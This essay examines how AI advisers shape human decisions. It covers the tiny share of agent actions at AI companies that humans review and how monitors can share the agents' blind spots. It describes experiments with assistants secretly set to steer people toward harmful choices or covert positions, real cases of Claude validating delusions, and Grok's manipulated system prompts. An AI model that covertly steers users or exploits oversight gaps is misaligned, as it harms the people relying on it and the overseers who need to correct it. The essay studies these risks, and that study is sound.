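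In the last stage, a person formally approves decisions without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows much less than her subordinate tends to ratify what he proposes, so he has the real authority. A minister already depends on civil servants in this way, but other experts can check their advice. If her adviser were a superintelligent system whose reasoning no expert could follow, the minister would keep only her formal authority.

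This stage is hard to reverse. The ministry would need economists who had kept in practice, the original evidence in a usable form, and enough time to do the work at human speed. It would also face the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A ministry can make it easier to go back by having staff do some complete assessments without the model each year, but it has to pay for work that will seem redundant as long as the model performs well.

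### What AI companies leave to their own systems

The companies that build AI models have gone furthest in delegating their own work to AI. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, calls this process "handoff". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents now do most of the routine work of AI research and much of the reviewing, and may soon take over important decisions. It attributes this largely to competition and to the delays caused by waiting for people. Anthropic says Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

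They claim that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside these companies, and the arithmetic is sound. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts that went to its safety and security teams. That is 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of sessions, assuming there were between 10 million and 100 million. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so an even smaller share of ordinary work reached a reviewer.

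At Anthropic the share is lower still. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that about 50 of them reach people after further automated review. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the monitor flags one or two cases in every thousand. The weekly total is therefore between 50 million and 100 million transcripts, of which people review at most about one in a million (0.0001 per cent).

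But these figures cover only dedicated safety review. They leave out engineers who read the code agents write for them and researchers who discard agents' results. If human code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, people there must be doing a lot of it. Automated checks are also far more extensive than human ones. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000. It is more accurate to say that safety teams personally read almost none of the agents' work.

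Reviewing a tiny share could still be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases. Fifty well-chosen transcripts may reveal more than a million random ones. But a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Outside testers have planted faults in agents' work to see whether the monitors catch them, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week. The calculation shows how heavily the human reviewers depend on the filter, though it overstates the likely delay because software already filters 100,000 flags a week before people see any, and a company could assign more staff in an emergency.

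The evidence is weaker on decisions. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. They infer this from an Anthropic figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task, such as a long experiment, from a general request while a person supervises. The figure doesn't measure who decides to release a model. Later in the paper, Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential decisions about whether to proceed.

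By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. Claude also at least "collaborates" in more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does large parts of a task under close human direction. These two figures are easy to confuse, and neither measures the share of decisions that Claude makes.

OpenAI's experience suggests that people have handed over less of the work than Pistillo and colleagues believe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, so people were still needed for more than half. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run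 finished models.

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard they are to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

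AI companies are unusual workplaces, and governments may not delegate as much work to AI as they do. Software accounts for nearly half of the actions AI agents take through Anthropic's public service, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Code is easier to delegate because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Officials can't test a briefing on retraining this way, which might make them more cautious. But if they do delegate, they will have less warning, for the same reason, that they have delegated too much.

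### Several suppliers and one opinion

Offices that depend on AI can choose different suppliers, so they need not all depend on one system. In July 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 77 per cent of the language-model use that businesses built into their own software. This estimate deserves some caution because Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The firm also found that OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent in under two years, so businesses evidently could change supplier, although most moved between a handful of companies.

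The term "algorithmic monoculture" compares many decision-makers who rely on one algorithm to many farmers who plant one crop, which a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this concentration can lower the quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is good and no comparable disaster occurs.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that is available to every firm. In some cases each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rivals do, yet the firms together hire worse candidates than if they had all kept their recruiters. This happens because a firm that chooses second benefits from an independent ranking of the remaining applicants, which it doesn't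 get if it uses the same algorithm as the first firm.

A similar loss can occur when people vote. Suppose five officials each have an 80 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a programme works, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would improve any one official's judgement, so each has a good reason to adopt it. If all five adopt it and repeat its answer, the majority will be right only 90 per cent of the time.

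Greater capability weakens this objection. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time would beat the panel, and a superintelligent one might do better still. But the remaining mistakes would affect every office that relied on the model, and fewer people would be able to notice them. When both options are reasonable, greater accuracy also wouldn't remove the model's leaning towards one of them, because that leaning isn't a mistake.

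Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, the most accurate advisers will also be the least independent of one another.

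If the ministry and its auditors each miss a serious flaw in a briefing with probability p, and c is the correlation between their failures, both miss it with probability p² + c × p × (1 − p). Suppose p is 10 per cent. If their failures are independent, c is 0 and both miss the flaw 1 per cent of the time. If they fail in exactly the same cases, c is 1 and both miss it 10 per cent of the time, so the audit adds nothing. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 per cent. Changing the auditors' supplier is worthwhile only if it lowers c.

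### A thousand officials

A shared leaning can have a surprisingly large effect when many people make the same kind of choice. Suppose 1,000 officials in different offices each choose between two reasonable options, A and B. They don't consult one another, and without advice they would split evenly. Each official's adviser is equally likely to lean towards A or B, and the official follows that leaning 86 per cent of the time. Anthropic researchers found this rate for analysts' choices of method in an experiment described in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

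If every official has a separate adviser, and the advisers' leanings are independent, the chance that any one official chooses A is 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14, or 50 per cent. The overall share choosing A typically differs from 50 per cent by about 1.6 percentage points (the standard deviation, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000)). Because the leanings cancel out, the share will fall between about 47 and 53 per cent in 19 cases out of 20, even though each official is heavily influenced.

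If all the officials share one adviser, about 86 per cent choose A when it leans towards A, and about 14 per cent do when it leans towards B. Each official follows advice as often as before, so interviewing them one at a time would reveal no difference between the two arrangements.

When only a fraction s of the officials share an adviser and the rest have independent ones, the expected share choosing the common adviser's option is 50 + 36 × s per cent:

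| Officials who share the adviser | Choose A if it leans towards A | Choose A if it leans towards B | Standard deviation around these shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 53.6% | 46.4% | 1.5 points |
| 25% | 59% | 41% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 68% | 32% | 1.4 points |
| All | 86% | 14% | 1.1 points |

Even the 10 per cent case could matter if the officials were voting, because the shared adviser's option would win a majority about 99 times in 100. If each office made its own decision instead, the same leaning would change only about 36 decisions in 1,000, which might be hard to detect and might not matter much.

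The 86 per cent figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers had told the agents to argue for their assigned options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports their warning that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. The analysts' final recommendations also moved less than their choices of method. When the agent favoured expanding a programme, 54 per cent of analysts supported expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. At those rates, 1,000 officials using the same adviser would cast 540 votes for expansion if it favoured expansion and 360 if it did not. The adviser's leaning would still decide the majority, though it would change the votes of fewer than a fifth of the officials. In reality, the officials would also talk to one another, and some would have strong views or local evidence. Discussion could expose the leaning or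 spread the adviser's arguments to people who had never used it.

Dividing the officials equally among several suppliers reduces the risk, but slowly. With k suppliers whose leanings are independent, the standard deviation of the overall share is roughly 36 / √k points as long as k is small. That is 36 points with one supplier, 18 with four and about 11 with ten. If any two suppliers lean the same way three times out of four, instead of half the time, the figure is still about 28 points with four suppliers and stays above about 25 however many there are.

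Kim and colleagues studied questions with known answers, so their results don't show how often models would agree when used as real advisers. Models may agree more or less often on questions with several reasonable answers. A government that wants independent advice would have to put the same open policy questions to each model and compare which way their answers lean before buying them.

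## How AI advice changes what people believe and choose

A shared adviser's leaning matters more when more people follow it. Researchers have measured this influence in two kinds of experiment. In some, an AI model openly argues for a position. In others, it helps with a piece of work, and the person using it may not realise that it favours anything. The ministry's model would influence officials mostly by helping with their work, but open persuasion is easier to measure, and it gives some idea of how much more influence a more capable system could have.

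### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against people who are good at changing minds. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

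In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. Other participants chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. An effect of 5 points means that persuasion left people 5 points more favourable to the proposal, on average, than a neutral chat did.

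Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

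| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points, while the most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. The AI models' lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, and their other leads come from an analysis that pools all three experiments.

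In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which is small enough to be chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so its staff knew the cause well. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage can extend from opinions to behaviour, but the sacrifice was small, and the result doesn't show that an AI could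 persuade someone to give up their savings.

Nobody argued the opposite case in any of these conversations. A minister who also hears independent objections from the treasury and the opposition should be harder to persuade. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to a friend or a doctor they already trust.

### Where the advantage came from

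The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI models replied with 294 words in less than a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. These models lost their advantage over the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

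The most likely explanation is the number of claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, while the restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their effects. This is only a correlation, and because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

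It is unclear why messages with more claims persuade people more. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one consideration that a particular reader cares about. Either way, people are responding to reasons, which is close to honest persuasion. But readers might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. A system that used this habit would be exploiting a weakness in their judgement, which is much closer to manipulation.

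Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at telling when someone was misleading them. The correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and how strongly the participant felt that the other party had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

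An earlier study that Hackenburg led, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on about 77,000 people and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A superintelligence might escape this trade-off, because it could presumably find enough true claims to support almost any reasonable position. Its users would be better informed about individual facts, but fact-checkers would lose one of the easiest ways to notice that something was wrong. They would find no false statements in the ministry's briefing, for example, even though it left out three studies.

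### Influence on expert judgement

Officials who ask a model to review research are delegating work, and they may not think of themselves as being persuaded. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment that tested the usual assumption about this arrangement, that the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The 86 per cent figure used for the thousand officials comes from this experiment.

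For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to evaluate an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code and had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend the programme to all its farms. To do so, they had to decide how to measure productivity, which comparison method to use, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options, and the choice could change how well the programme appeared to work.

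For each of the four decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The researchers told the agent to make the best honest case for its assigned option, without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

Researchers who study people's reliance on machines usually ask questions with known answers, then count how often people follow the machine when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. That doesn't work when both options are defensible, because neither choice is a mistake. The coin flip solves this problem. If chance alone decides which option the agent favours, the analysts should match it about half the time unless it influences them.

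Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. An analyst was about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Agreement was lowest on which farms to cover, at 81 per cent, and highest on how to measure productivity, at 92 per cent, according to Obozrevatel.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent then favoured the other option, but in only 6 per cent when it agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts can explain very little of the difference.

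The agent had a smaller effect on the final recommendation (54 versus 36 per cent support for extending the programme), and the evidence for that effect is weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the researchers' main analysis gave a p-value of 0.069. This means that if the agent's leaning made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers conventionally look for less than 5 per cent. A simpler analysis, which didn't adjust for differences between the participants, gave 3.7 per cent.

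When the analysts gave way to the agent on technical details, they also gave up some control over the decision that mattered. The agent influenced how they estimated the programme's benefits. By the time they made a recommendation, they had that estimate and a threshold for judging the programme, a 3 to 4 per cent rise in productivity, so their recommendation largely followed from the estimate.

Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the analysts' recommendations to extend or end the programme using only the agents' randomly assigned leanings on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, an official could ignore a model's advice on whether to fund retraining and still reach the conclusion it recommended, because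 she had accepted its definition of success.

### What the experts noticed

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit.

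The agent didn't necessarily fool the analysts. People often give a colleague's good argument as their own reason later, and it may really have become their reason. TecnoAndroid similarly argues that choosing to follow a sound argument isn't the same as surrendering one's judgement. The experiment can't show how many analysts found the arguments convincing and how many just went along with them.

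This case also doesn't fit neatly into the account of manipulation by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. The agent's leaning was covert, but it gave the analysts honest reasons they could inspect, and nobody had told it to exploit their weaknesses. The problem is that the analysts heard a good case for one option and no comparable case for the other. An auditor reading their explanations would see sensible reasons from qualified people and have no way of knowing that a coin flip lay behind them.

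There are other reasons to be careful with the 86 per cent figure besides the deliberately strong leanings. The researchers tested only one task with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. They had no comparison group working with an equally opinionated human colleague, so the result doesn't show that an AI agent is more influential than a confident statistician would be. The analysts also had little reason to care which measure of farm productivity they used, whereas a minister who has campaigned against retraining programmes would be harder to persuade.

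Eleven of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited chose not to use an agent. Mediafax reports that six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and that the median time was 90 minutes without an agent and 65 with one. Those who worked alone were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Still, a ministry that banned such tools to protect its officials' independence might get worse analysis.

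The researchers suggest a milder precaution, asking experts for their own view before the agent gives its recommendation. This would at least record when experts changed their minds. The 60 per cent of reversals suggests that it wouldn't be enough by itself, so the agent could also set out the case for both options. That would depend on the agent arguing both cases equally well, which would be hard to check if it were much better at the work than its readers.

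People were bad at recognising influence on their judgement long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings and asked estate agents and students to value the homes. The asking prices swayed both groups about equally, despite the agents' expertise. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

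TecnoAndroid reports another set of experiments, in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions and allowed them to answer that they didn't know. People shown an incorrect AI suggestion were much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising mistakes helped only slightly. These participants were not specialists working in their own field, but the results suggest that people defer to AI even when the options aren't equally good.

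### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agents in the farm experiment gained nothing from the options they favoured. Other researchers have tested systems that serve an advertiser or work against the user. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that could work advertisements into its answers. People struggled to notice the advertisements and tended to prefer the answers that contained hidden ones. This suggests that customer satisfaction is a poor test of whether an adviser is impartial.

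*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, describes an experiment on financial and emotional decisions. The 233 participants talked to either a neutral assistant or one secretly set up to steer them towards a harmful option. Those with a manipulative assistant moved towards harmful options more often. Giving the assistant explicit psychological tactics made little further difference.

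Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction remains largely untested. The results above show that current systems can do this to some extent, but the experiment had no human manipulators for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI does it better than a skilled salesman. Hackenburg and colleagues did compare AI with skilled people, but they didn't ask either to persuade participants to act against their own interests.

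### Influence in everyday conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how often worrying influence might occur outside experiments. They studied about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, using an automated tool to classify the conversations without reading them individually.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is worthless scrub. It might leave her beliefs accurate but pressure her into ranking economic growth above conservation,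 which isn't her real view. Or she might know what she thinks but, being short of time, have the assistant write her public comment and submit it even though it doesn't express her position.

By this definition, neither relying on an assistant nor losing a skill is in itself disempowering. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. The restriction is sensible, but it makes disempowerment hard to observe, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They counted conversations that could lead someone to distorted beliefs, or in which she handed over to the assistant a moral judgement or a decision that depended on her values.

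Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, the most common kind was a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or about 1,150 in the sample. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

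In some conversations Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that they were being persecuted. In others it told users that people they had described were "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages and said when to send them. The researchers also found some evidence of actual harm. A few users sent messages Claude had drafted, then regretted it and felt the words weren't really theirs.

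The less severe cases may matter more in the long run. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, people may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started submitting ratings.

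Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to conversations in general. A person who wants a definite answer about her marriage may well prefer an assistant that gives one to an assistant that asks what she wants. That preference might be reasonable, or she might regret it a month later. A developer that judged its model by immediate approval could miss the problem or make it worse.

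The low rate of severe cases is reassuring about one kind of harm, but it is little evidence about hidden leanings. The ministry's briefing contains no delusions, flattery or moral pronouncements, so a tool that examined one conversation at a time might well classify it as harmless. Someone would have reason to suspect the briefing only after comparing it with the research it left out, or with many other briefings on the same subject. Influence over ordinary judgements could therefore be much more common than these rates suggest, although the study does not estimate how common it is.

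### Whether a superintelligence would persuade much better

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be extremely good at persuasion, and Bengio and colleagues compare its advantage to that of an adult over a child. Experiments on open persuasion offer only limited support for this, because current models beat expert humans mainly by writing more and faster. A system can extend that advantage only so far, because people have to read what it writes.

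An unrestricted AI conversation lasted about 6.5 exchanges. At 294 words a reply, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words, or about eight minutes of reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute. Increasing the number of claims from 12 to 37 made the models about 4 points more persuasive. If each further tripling had the same effect, another 4 points would require more than 100 claims and, at the same density, about 24 minutes of reading. A superintelligence could easily write a million words, but the extra text would not persuade a reader who stopped after three pages.

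A superintelligent system would therefore have to choose its words better, and the evidence on whether it could do so can support either side. When limited to human length, current models were no more persuasive than the best debaters. The estimated differences between individual human persuaders of the same kind were also small, typically less than a point. Perhaps nobody can persuade a stranger who already has opinions much more than this in 300 words.

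On the other hand, good human performers can be similar in ability and still fall well short of what is possible. The best chess players are fairly evenly matched, and computers now beat all of them easily. But chess has fixed rules and a player can't reject a checkmate, whereas a person can refuse to be persuaded, ask somebody else or end the conversation. We therefore can't tell from chess how far the limit on persuasion lies above human performance.

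A superintelligent adviser might be more persuasive because it knows its user well. In the experiments, each person talked with a model for a quarter of an hour, while an adviser that had worked with a minister for years could learn which arguments she tends to accept. The 2025 study of 19 models gives some reason to doubt that this would help much, because tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion much less than training a model to persuade did. However, the study used only limited information about each person. Nobody has yet tested how persuasive a capable system could be if it had years of someone's drafts, questions and changes of mind.

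The difficulty of getting people's attention also limits open persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those who do. Few voters would spend 14 minutes debating housing policy with a stranger unless they were paid. An AI campaigner would face the same difficulty as a human one, and platforms might also block it from contacting people.

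An AI adviser doesn't have to compete for attention, because its users come to it. A minister's officials may consult it dozens of times a week because they lack the time to read the research themselves. Although this lack of time makes people harder to persuade through long arguments, it also makes them more dependent on a system that selects what goes into a one-page summary.

The farm experiment is therefore a better guide to the ministry than the contests with debaters. Analysts already followed the agent's leaning on 86 per cent of the decisions, so even a perfect persuader could add only 14 percentage points. But a more capable system might influence a wider range of decisions. The analysts could understand both options, and they had a number and a threshold to guide their final recommendation. An official who could follow neither the analysis nor the reasons for the threshold would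 have less basis for judging the system's advice.

A superintelligent adviser might also be able to make a poor option look defensible. The farm experiment provides no direct evidence about this, since all its options were reasonable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' experiments show that people will accept wrong answers to questions they find difficult, and far more questions would be difficult for people relative to a superintelligence. But the same system could also make good options easier to understand, and an official who usually benefits from its advice has good reason to trust it. Greater capability is dangerous here only if the system also has a bias that nobody corrects.

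### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of open persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

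A single conversation with a very persuasive system is unlikely to change anyone's politics for long, but the effect of repeated conversations is still unknown. If the lasting effects added up, ten conversations would leave a person about 19 points more favourable months later. If each conversation only restored an effect that had faded, the person would never move much beyond 13 points and would drift back once the conversations stopped. The difference matters for a system that people consult every day, and an experiment would have to follow the same people for months to measure it.

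A temporary change of mind is enough to alter many decisions, so when people consult an adviser just before they decide, its effect at that moment matters more than how long the effect lasts. The people who gave to Save the Children didn't get their money back when the effect wore off. If a briefing makes the minister slightly more favourable to retraining on the afternoon she signs the funding agreement, the programme may run for five years, even if she would have refused a week later.

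Even the 1.9 points that remained months later would be valuable to a campaign that could produce them across a whole electorate, although a change in agreement on a 100-point scale is not the same as a change in votes. Rival campaigns could use equally persuasive systems, and their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could even help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. But they warn that equal access would still leave considerable power with the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. If both campaigns used a model that argued well for lower taxes and weakly for higher ones, equal access would not remove the advantage of the side that wanted lower taxes.

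## Who or what sets the direction of the influence

A model may favour one side of an argument because its developer chose that or a government required it. Someone could also have secretly added a line to the model's standing instructions or trained it to serve them. The model could be pursuing a goal of its own, or it could have acquired the bias in training without anyone intending it. A minister might read the same briefing in every case, but she would need to question different people and request different records to find the cause.

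### Instructions at the time of use

The quickest way to give a model a leaning is to change its system prompt. The new text takes effect at once for everyone who uses the product, without retraining.

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. Newsday (2025) reports that the subject came up in exchanges about baseball, video games and a streaming service. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?", Grok replied with a comment about attacks on white farmers. Musk had often expressed similar views.

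xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review process. As Cheddar noted, xAI didn't say who had made the change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop staff from editing them without review. In February it had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

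An instruction leaves clearer evidence than any other source of a leaning. It is readable text, and a well-kept edit history shows when it changed and who changed it. But the company holds that history, and the public has only xAI's word that the employee acted alone. Outsiders noticed the change because it was clumsy. Golbeck suspected that a mistake had made the answer come up far more often than intended. If Grok had raised the subject only with people who asked about South Africa, many of them might have taken it for the model's ordinary answer.

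The *New York Times* later tested how far such instructions could move Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", and the company temporarily withdrew that instruction. A version for businesses without these system prompts gave much more neutral answers.

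System prompts were therefore a powerful but imprecise way to steer a 2025 model. A more capable model would presumably follow subtle instructions more exactly, so outsiders would find them harder to notice. The person who writes the instructions doesn't need a political motive. A contractor setting up the ministry's model might tell it to be constructive about government programmes just to avoid gloomy briefings.

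### Training choices and the demands of states

Developers shape a model's leanings during training by choosing the text it learns from, rewarding some kinds of answers over others, and deciding which requests it should refuse. These leanings are part of the model, so they can persist when a customer writes a new system prompt. The staff who wrote the training guidelines would know what they intended, but not everything the model learned. The evidence would be in those guidelines, the training data and any published model specification, which states how the developer wants its model to behave.

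Researchers have studied state demands most closely in China. Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and services offered to the public must register before they launch. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, counts 611 generative AI services registered by November 2025.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent for the Chinese models and 0 to 3 per cent for the Western ones. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu conclude that technology and markets can't fully explain them.

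A high refusal rate could still come from general caution rather than political control. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models the same requests, changing only the setting to China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help even with peaceful pro-government rallies. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

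*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with influence campaigns, included 50 factual claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests involving these claims and 70 per cent of those involving harmless political claims, so its refusals seem to reflect general caution. Some of the Chinese models' refusals, by contrast, reflected political censorship.

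These comparisons show what triggers a restriction, but not who imposed it. Liu and colleagues point out that models from different countries also differ in training data, design and developers' choices, so comparing countries can't prove that regulation caused the gap. They found the same pattern in models whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that some restrictions may remain when people outside China use these models.

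A state can also influence models that it doesn't regulate. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that state-controlled media appears in training data and can make a model's answers more favourable to the institutions that the media promotes. Osmonbekov reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) that researchers also found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The state chose what its newspapers would print and the developers chose to collect a lot of Chinese text, but neither had to intend the leaning that resulted.

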